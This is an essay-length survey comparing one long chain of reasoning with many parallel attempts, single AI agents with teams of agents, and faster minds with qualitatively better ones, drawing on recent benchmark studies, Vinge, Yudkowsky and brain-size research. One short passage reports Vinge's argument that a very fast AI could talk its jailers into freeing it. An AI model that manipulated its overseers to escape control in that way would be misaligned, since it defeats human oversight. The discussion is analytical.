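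In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Yuxi Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems are inherently serial, including simulating physical systems and making long series of decisions. If they are right, progress on these problems requires more sequential steps, and adding parallel computation cannot replace those steps. They want designers of models and chips to pay more attention to serial computation.

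This is still a hypothesis about which problems matter. P and NC classify problems by how their hardest cases scale, but a practical problem has a particular size and may have a shortcut or a good approximate answer. For example, simulating next week's weather exactly takes many sequential time steps, but a trained model can produce a useful forecast in far fewer.

### One long attempt or eight short ones

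Galanti and colleagues compared trained reasoning with separate attempts on three sets of programming tasks. They used two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. Both have the same size and design, but their developers trained them separately, so this is not quite one model used in two ways. Sample tests chose among the attempts:

| Tasks | One direct attempt | Eight direct attempts | One attempt with long reasoning | Eight attempts with long reasoning |
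|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.9% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.8% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 62.2% |

Eight direct attempts and one long attempt scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other on every set, but differed more in time and energy use. On MBPP+, the eight direct attempts took less than half the time and energy of the long one. On HumanEval+, the long attempt was more accurate and took less time and energy. Neither approach was consistently better, and doing both gave the best results on all three sets.

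These experiments disagree partly because they compared different things:

| Experiment | What the extra steps were | How the separate attempts were judged | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | More working after "Wait" | Vote | Separate attempts |
| Gu and colleagues | Revising a finished answer | Vote or tests | Separate attempts |
| Sharma and Chopra | Building on earlier reasoning | Vote | Longer reasoning |
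| Sinha and colleagues | Writing out the working | Vote | Longer reasoning |
| Galanti and colleagues | Trained reasoning | Sample tests | Depended on the tasks |

Separate attempts worked better than further steps when the model had already finished reasoning. Gu and colleagues let models reason until they stopped on their own and gave a first answer, then gave them that answer without most of the reasoning behind it. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens and passed its reasoning to the next, so further steps could complete unfinished work.

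The number of reasoning steps a model takes in sequence also matters. If a model adds a hundred numbers without working through the steps, its answer is almost never right, so taking a majority vote over many such answers doesn't help. More attempts can help with a short programming task, which may have several good solutions, because one correct attempt is enough if a test can identify it.

This suggests that the laboratory should let an emulation finish a line of thought before running copies. After that, running a copy saved before the emulation started may be more useful than running the original for another hour. The copy would approach the question fresh, like the people who guessed again after three weeks, but it would share all the original's habits and false beliefs.

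### Where the gains stop

Most of the benefit of separate attempts comes early. On MBPP+, the coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 69.6% with one attempt to 78.0% with eight, but only to 78.6% with fifty. In a vote, extra attempts make the result settle on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, and after that they change nothing.

Extra attempts help more when the system is better at picking out a correct answer. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, a compressed version of the same model solved 46.3% of tasks in one attempt. With fifty attempts, at least one was right on 76.4% of tasks, but using the sample tests to choose among them gave a correct program on only 67.9%. When the model had to write its own tests, this fell to 53.5%. Galanti and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on the model's tests, so no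 way of counting the results could separate them.

Asking a model to check its own work also has limits. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole running total before adding each new number. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it had without the checks. Qwen models trained to reason hardly benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

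Models fail to solve other problems even after hundreds of attempts. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks in 500 attempts. If it had a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would fail all 500 less than 1% of the time, so its chance on most of these tasks must be below 1%.

Repeated failure doesn't always mean that a task is too hard, though. In a separate experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, only about a quarter of the answers on LiveCodeBench had the program in the format the scoring system required. For 93 of the 175 tasks, none of the 50 attempts did. The scoring system marked all of those attempts wrong, so they are little help in judging which of those tasks the model could have solved.

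## Teams of AI agents against a single agent

Voting combines attempts at a question that are made independently. AI companies also build teams in which copies of a model divide a job and exchange messages. Each copy is an *agent*, a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result, then chooses the next action.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

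- Separate workers: three agents each attempt the task, and a program strings their answers together without comparing them.
- A coordinator: a lead agent divides the task among three workers, reads their reports and can send them out again, for up to five rounds.
- Debate: three agents read and criticise each other's work over three rounds and try to agree on an answer.
- A hybrid: a coordinator leads the workers, who can also send each other some messages directly.

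### One question through a coordinator

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a coordinator that divides a question among worker agents, which search the web. One test was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team found the answer, but a single agent searching for one thing after another did not.

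The lead agent first writes a plan and saves it in a separate memory, because the system cuts off part of the agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then writes instructions for each worker, which should cover the goal, the format of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of that worker's share of the task. In the board members task, one worker might get the companies from A to D. That worker sees its instructions and its own findings, but not those of the other workers.

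A worker may read dozens of pages and send back only a list of names. Suppose it took one company's directors from a two-year-old page and didn't mention the page's date. Another worker, looking up a different company, might read that one of those directors has since resigned, but leave this out because it isn't part of its task. Between them, the two workers have read enough to correct the list, but the lead agent will repeat the mistake.

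Vague instructions also waste effort. When an early version of the lead agent told its workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain the loss with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has read and thought, and M the messages that a team would pass on from the same material. Write I(Y; C) for the amount of information that C carries about Y. Since M contains nothing about the answer that was not already in C,

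$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

A perfect reader would therefore do at least as well with the full material as with the messages. Real models, however, overlook facts in long texts, so a good summary can help them. The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the material in front of it, but several workers can together read more than fits into one agent's working text.

### Divisible work and step-by-step work

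Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. The table gives average success rates, with the best and the worst of the four kinds of team:

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | about 55% (separate workers) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: facts scattered over many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (separate workers) |
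| WorkBench: office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (separate workers) |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (separate workers) |
| Terminal-Bench: tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate workers) | 27.8% (coordinator) |
| PlanCraft: making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (separate workers) |

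The finance questions are easy to split among agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news and the regulators' decisions, another can read the companies' filings, and a third can assess the effect on the business. None of them needs the others' results to begin.

PlanCraft shows the opposite. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid and made the wall, all in three turns. In a team, a coordinator had one worker look up the recipe, a second check the available materials, and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the materials. The team's discussion was longer than the task itself and used up its tokens.

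Separate workers came last in five of the six tests, but this is weak evidence about the value of extra copies. The tests used about the worst possible rule for combining the workers' answers, with no vote and no step to pick the best one.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. Their own results fit this only loosely. Debate helped on WorkBench, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and using a coordinator hurt performance on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The effect is also no longer statistically significant when they account for all the data coming from just six tests. Better models also don't always gain less from teams. Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, and the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro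 from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%.

### Who used more tokens

A fair comparison gives the team and the single agent the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues say they did this, with an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while a coordinator's three workers could each take three steps per round for five rounds, or 45 in all. Coordinator teams also had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents. Since their success rate was almost the same, they must have used about three times as many tokens.

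Some of the gain on finance questions may therefore come from extra searching that a single agent could also have done. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse even though they probably used more computation.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent, but Anthropic didn't try to match their token use. In the company's experience, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

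The company thinks that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of another web-search test, the number of tokens used accounted alone for 80% of the variation in performance. But replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Equal amounts of thinking

Tran and Kiela set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of team, with four models from 2025. Their questions required several facts in a chain, such as finding where the architect of the museum that owns a certain painting was born. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams:

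| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate | Separate workers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, no design has room for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, dividing the budget hurts every team, and it hurts the separate workers most. At 10,000 tokens, debate and separate workers perform almost as well as the single agent, so with a large budget most teams offer no advantage over it.

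The systems did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and the teams often used more of them than the single agent did. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning when it ran as a sequence of workers as when it ran alone, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

The one partial exception was debate among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder of the two question sets, it scored three to five percentage points higher than the single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering, this lead shrank by more than half on average. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by making the model consider different interpretations, which it could also do alone.

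Teams also did better when the text was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela replaced random parts of the text with meaningless tokens and tested a Qwen model on it, both as a single agent and as a sequence of workers. The single agent did better when 30% of the text was replaced, but the sequence did clearly better at 70%, perhaps because working in stages helped the model separate useful information from noise.

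None of these agents could search the web or use other tools, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's experience with questions that require more reading than fits in one agent's context window.

### A million moves in order

Teams did worst on step-by-step planning, but Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed a task of more than a million steps by dividing it as finely as possible (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a larger version of the disc puzzle that Shaw gave her students. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six discs.

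Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning, for each move. Each call supplied the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the position after it. The system repeated the call until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

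Suppose that the model is right with probability p on each call, and that all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With p at 99.9%, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made no mistakes.

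Meyerson and colleagues' method worked partly because the model never had to find a strategy. They distinguish insight (working out what to do) from execution (doing it), and they tested only execution. They also knew in advance what counted as one step. Few real projects come already divided into steps, although in a preliminary experiment agents divided long multiplications into smaller problems themselves, with promising results.

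Voting also required nearly independent errors. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten mistakes, and the two sets would have matched if the same difficult moves always caused them.

Some errors in the full run were correlated. The model's first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, the model was often repeating the same reasoning, and about one answer in ten was wrong.

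Voting didn't reduce the serial depth of the puzzle. Copies can vote on one move at the same time, but the next vote cannot start until the system has chosen that move. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days, no matter how many copies voted.

### Copies as colleagues

Copies of a model have the same skills, can write in the same format, and don't need to be hired. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares a growing team of agents to a growing firm and suggests weighing what each additional agent contributes against what it costs.

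Some of Brooks's training delay remains, though, because a new worker agent starts with only the information in its instructions. The coordinator could pass on everything it has read, but then the company would have to pay for every worker to process it.

Communication also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

$$2.72 \times (n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

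This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. That is less than the fourfold growth in Brooks's worst case, but each agent still has to communicate more. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, while the total kept rising with team size. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so teams of eight didn't necessarily build the best ones.

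Good division of work still saves time. Anthropic reports that running workers in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent has to wait for every worker in a group to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole team, which is a form of process loss.

### Mixing different models

A company could try to reduce the errors that copies share by putting different models in one team.

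Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web-search questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The seven teams with a coordinator all scored lower than a team using only the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The six that debated scored higher by an average of two points. Each team answered about 100 questions, so chance could easily move a score by five points.

These experiments are a poor test of whether variety reduces shared errors. Twelve of the teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, so any benefit from different errors had to make up for a weaker member. Only one team combined models from two companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as coordinator and GPT-5 as workers. It got 17% right, 20 percentage points less than the team it was compared with.

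The baselines are uncertain as well. A team with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as coordinator and Sonnet 4.5 as workers scored 42%. Kim and colleagues report the all-Sonnet 4.5 team's score as 32% in one place and 43% in another, so mixing the models either clearly helped or slightly hurt.

A better experiment would combine equally strong models from different companies and count how often they make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each copy as an easier way to make errors less alike, but they didn't need to do this for their puzzle.

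### What only a team has solved

None of these studies clearly shows a team solving problems that the same model could not have solved alone with the same amount of computation. On the finance questions, the teams probably used more computation than the single agent. Anthropic's team of agents certainly did, and it combined two models.

Tran and Kiela come closest to a fair test. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, they compared a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with a team of agents working in sequence on 1,175 questions. The team got 72 right that the single agent missed, the single agent got 124 right that the team missed, both got 265 right, and both missed 714. The single agent may be able to solve some of the 72, because in nine of them it wrote down the right answer while reasoning and then gave a different one. Finding out how many it could solve would require running it on all 72 again,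 several times.

Meyerson and colleagues claim a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that their system solved a problem that a single agent can't solve. Their evidence is that models fail when they have to produce the whole solution alone. They didn't test a single agent that had the same budget, cleared its working text after every move, and got several tries at each move. That agent would make exactly the same calls to the same model as their team. Their result is therefore better evidence for the value of short texts and frequent checks than for the value of many agents.

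The same could be true of the search for board members. A single agent could look up the companies from A to D, save the names, clear its working text and go on to the next group. If that worked, the team's advantage would be finishing sooner. Anthropic's account doesn't compare the team with a single agent working this way.

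## One larger mind against many smaller ones

A single agent might have found all the board members eventually, because every step was within its ability and it only needed time and good notes. Other problems may be beyond a mind no matter how long it works or how many copies help it. Bostrom thought solving these would take a better mind, not just faster minds or more of them.

In the best-known illustration, Vinge (1993) asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight. He suspected that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind, which he found hard to describe.

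Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times as fast as its jailers could work out how to talk its way free within a few years of its own time, or a minute or two of theirs.

Hutter compares humans with dogs, then dogs with worms, and says that dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster. He admits that nobody can say exactly what makes humans more intelligent.

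The usual example for adding more brains, rather than speeding one up, is chimpanzees. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who claims that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra in a million years, even if a device could copy skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. Nobody can run that test, but there is some evidence about simpler mathematics. Researchers at Kyoto University taught a chimpanzee called Ai to match the numerals up to nine with the right number of objects, and each new numeral took her about as long as the one before. Children who have learned the first few numbers usually realise that each further number means one more, and can then keep counting. Given more years or more companions, chimpanzees might learn more numerals without any of them discovering that rule.

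### Doing any computation by hand

One reply is that a difference in quality is only a difference in speed. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and showed that one such machine can imitate any other. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so if a superintelligent mind is a computation, a person could carry it out by hand, given enough time. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* asks whether a quality superintelligence would then differ from a human in anything but speed.

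Yudkowsky answers with the example of a person who simulates von Neumann on paper tape and still doesn't understand linear algebra. The tape holds a usable representation of linear algebra that the person's brain lacks. Yudkowsky compares this to the standard reply to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. The reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

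The person and the tape together can do linear algebra, but almost all of that ability comes from the program on the tape. Yudkowsky remarks that even an immortal mouse would count as capable of any computation in this sense. If a mouse would do as well as a person, the argument is no evidence of how intelligent either one is.

Some people in the reading group doubted that a human could do it. One had worked through a Turing machine by hand for a class and thought that even a very large team would struggle, because people make too many mistakes. Another replied that people could arrange the work to tolerate errors.

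Repeating each step would be enough if the mistakes were independent. Suppose the person gets 5% of steps wrong, and one second of von Neumann's thinking takes 10<sup>14</sup> steps. Doing every step 41 times and keeping the majority answer would reduce the chance of any mistake in that second to about 0.5%. At one step per second, it would also lengthen the work from three million years to 130 million.

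### A speed-up that keeps growing

A mind's quality isn't only its speed. Even with simple methods for sorting a list, no fixed speed-up makes a crude method equal to a better one. A crude method compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better one takes about n × log₂ n, so the speed-up the crude method needs to match it grows with n.

| Items in the list | Steps for the crude method | Steps for the better method | Speed-up needed to keep pace |
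|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10<sup>18</sup> | 30 billion | 33 million times |

A computer that runs the crude method a hundred times as fast keeps up on the shortest list but falls far behind on the others. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in chess, where the older Stockfish needed a bigger time advantage to keep up with the newer one in longer games.

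Another comment in the reading group points out that a better method can also suddenly make a task possible. Suppose the task is to divide a large group of people into two teams so that as many friendships as possible cross between them. Dividing people at random gets, on average, at least half of the best possible number. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 gets at least 87.8% on average. If the task requires 85%, their method reaches it routinely. Random division might also reach 85% after repeated tries, but for a large group the number of tries could be astronomical.

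For any problem that both minds can solve, some speed-up would let the weaker one finish as quickly as the stronger one. But the speed-up needed depends on the problem, and it can be larger than physics allows.

### Somebody has to write the program

A faster computer also doesn't give its user the program to run. In the reading group's example, a monkey receives an unimaginably fast computer that can run any program. The monkey wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. A person would do better, but could still use only the programs that people can think of.

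The monkey could in principle try every program. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about 10<sup>283</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. Somebody would also have to recognise the right program when it appeared. The person simulating von Neumann avoids this search only by starting with a description of von Neumann's brain, which already contains the ability in question.

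People do have an advantage over dogs and monkeys here, because they can follow written instructions they did not invent. Yudkowsky also concedes that every future technology people can imagine seems to require only human powers of abstraction. He doesn't consider this strong evidence that greater powers would be useless, and people would be unlikely to imagine technologies that need such powers.

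### Larger brains among humans

Adding neurons to a brain differs from adding people to a group, because the new neurons connect directly to the old ones. If this improved thinking, people with larger brains should do better on intelligence tests. They do, but only slightly. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies that had measured people's brains with scanners, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Earlier estimates were mostly higher:

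| Estimate | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Pooled studies, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Selected studies of healthy adults, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers chose different studies, and because some adjusted the figures upwards when the volunteers varied less in ability than the general population. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis in many defensible ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, three quarters of which were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the average. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* cites a single study of 13,608 adults that found a correlation of 0.19.

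With a correlation of 0.24, brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the larger brain has the higher IQ in about 58 out of 100 random pairs.

Brain volume typically varies by about a tenth of the average, so a brain 10% larger than average goes with an IQ about 3.6 points higher. No healthy human brain is anywhere near twice the average size, so extending this trend in a straight line to a doubled brain, which would give 36 extra points, goes far beyond the data. Larger brains also may not be the cause of the higher scores. Yudkowsky notes that good nutrition in childhood, or resistance to parasites, could increase both brain size and IQ. He also points out that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

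### Humans and chimpanzees

The difference between species is much larger. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (Bradbury, 2005) gives an average of 1,300 grams for human brains and 300 to 500 grams for great ape brains. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

But human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in proportions and shape as well as size. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compared brain scans of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees. The regions that control movement and sense touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large in humans, while one region at the front of the brain was four times as large. According to *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size*, the human brain is also slightly twisted, with the right side protruding at the front and the left side at the back, and the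 twist doesn't depend on the brain's size.

Other species show how much the brain's organisation matters. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a brain of about 60 grams, only slightly lighter than some macaque monkeys' brains. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that almost all of the capybara's cortex deals with the senses and movement, leaving little association cortex, which combines information from different sources. Neanderthals had brains of about 1,500 millilitres, compared with 1,350 for modern humans, according to *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*.

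Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. But size may still have mattered. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better organisation had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better organisation made extra neurons more valuable. If so, size and organisation worked together, and it may be impossible to say how much each contributed.

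### How much credit belongs to culture

Humans also outnumber chimpanzees and can tell each other what they have learned. Nobody invented linear algebra alone, so part of the gap between the species is a difference between groups rather than individuals. The more of human success we attribute to writing and large populations, the less we can attribute to individual brains. Yudkowsky compares this to dividing a portfolio's known total return between shares and bonds.

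Bostrom cites isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who can do far more than other animals without belonging to a large society. But *Superintelligence 5* notes that even an isolated band has inherited knowledge from many earlier generations.

Chimpanzees raised by people are better evidence. Since the 1930s, researchers have brought up several in human homes, with teachers and human company, and some learned dozens of signs or more. None came close to learning school mathematics, which most human children in similar homes can do. Culture may have been necessary for algebra, but a chimpanzee's brain can't make full use of human culture.

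### One large network or several small ones

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can choose their size. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. To make an *ensemble*, researchers train several networks separately, usually from different random starting values, and average their outputs. The networks cannot use one another's intermediate results.

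Suppose each layer of a network has 1,000 units, and each unit connects to all 1,000 in the next layer, making a million connections. Two such networks have two million connections per layer. A single network with 2,000 units per layer has four million, because each half also connects to the other half. Running it takes about as much computation as running four of the small networks. Training can use the extra connections to let one part of the network build on the results of another.

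Several smaller networks sometimes do better than one larger one. In 2020, Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues found that ensembles of image-recognition networks could be more accurate than a single larger network while using less computation. That year, Ekaterina Lobacheva and colleagues found that several medium-sized networks could do better than one large network with as many parameters as all of them combined.

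In September 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied what happens when language models are trained with plentiful computing power but little text. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, in runs that were tiny by current standards, and extrapolated the trends to unlimited size. They estimated that a growing ensemble of models would eventually predict text better than a single model of any size.

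The researchers then trained one small model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble, and it kept 83% of the benefit. So one small network could do most of what the ensemble did, but ordinary training on the same text hadn't produced one that could. In this case, having several minds helped mostly with learning, because their separate random errors partly cancelled out.

### Many attempts by a smaller model

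In an ensemble each network learns separately, but many attempts by one language model all come from the same training. In an early comparison from 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra computation at test time could beat a model 14 times its size on mathematics problems when both used the same total computation. This worked only for problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, using the computation for a larger model worked better.

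In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts to fix each of a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But they counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests, so the comparison is fair only if someone can always pick out the correct attempt.

Voting did worse in a September 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues. When models received one word per turn in the paper's word-list addition task, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted many more turns before making a mistake. Voting had fallen well short of written reasoning for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and it also didn't make that model as reliable as a larger one that answered directly.

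The researchers matched the number of votes to the tokens the small model would have used for written reasoning, not to the computation the larger model needed. This probably favoured the small model. The next larger Gemma model has 27 billion parameters and needs about 2.25 times as much computation per token, so matching its computation would have allowed only two or three votes.

In 2026 programming results from Galanti and colleagues, a smaller model needed far more attempts to match a larger one on the harder of two benchmarks. On MBPP+, eight attempts by their 7-billion-parameter model did as well as one direct attempt by Qwen3-30B. On LiveCodeBench, which is harder, the smaller model needed 500 attempts to produce a correct program for about as many tasks as Qwen3-30B solved in one. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its single attempt needed less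 arithmetic per token than any one of the 500. The two models had different training, so size doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What passes between the parts

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several internal circuits that do the same job and correct each other. Voting on finished answers didn't reproduce the benefit. One likely reason is that parts of a single network exchange partial results before any of them has reached an answer. Suppose one circuit narrows a word's number to 41 or 47, and another determines the last digit. Together they can get the number right before adding it to the total. Two separate attempts exchange nothing until each has a total, and a vote between two different totals can't show which digit was uncertain.

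Far more information also passes between the layers of one model than between models that exchange text. A language model might pass its state from one layer to the next as 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits per token. Each token it writes comes from a list of perhaps 100,000, so it conveys at most 17 bits. Not all of the 80,000 bits are useful, but another model that reads only the token can't recover the ones that are.

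Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that human speech conveys about 39 bits per second. The corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million nerve fibres. Even if each fibre carried only one bit per second, together they would carry about five million times as much information as speech.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the brain's two halves to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed some of these patients pictures that only the right half of the brain could see. The patients usually couldn't say what they had seen, because the left half controls speech in most people, but they could pick out the object with their left hand. In some ways, the surgery had left each patient with two minds that couldn't share what they saw.

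Surprisingly, the patients' conversation and intelligence test scores often changed little. Cutting the widest connection in the brain should have done much more damage if all intelligent thought required constant exchange between the halves. But these brains had developed with that connection intact, and each half kept its own internal connections and what it had already learned. Some deeper connections between the halves also remained. The patients are therefore weaker evidence about whether two halves that had never been connected could have learned as much.

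### Joining separate minds

If the difference lies in how much minds exchange and how early, a better connection could turn several minds into something like one. Vinge proposed treating a team linked by computers as a "combination organism", and he expected a strongly superhuman mind to have some very capable minds among its parts. Yudkowsky gives his opponent in the chimpanzee argument a similar reply, that people may be only 1% of the way across the threshold of communication, and that thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins" might achieve far more than the same number who could only talk.

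Language models can already share their internal states directly, to a limited extent. In October 2025 Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network that passes one model's internal state into another. Pairs of models connected this way answered test questions faster and about three to five percentage points more accurately than pairs that exchanged text. The second model received the state only after the first had processed the question, so the two didn't work together throughout.

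An artificial bridge as wide as the corpus callosum could connect two emulations and carry signals between them throughout every thought. It would then be hard to say whether they were two minds or one. The connection alone might not help, because each brain would have to learn what the other's signals meant. Two adult brains store the same memory in different patterns of neurons, although new copies of one emulation would start with the same patterns.

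Distance would also matter. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience that as a delay of five seconds. Two such emulations in cities that far apart could exchange messages, but the delay would be too long for them to think as a single mind.
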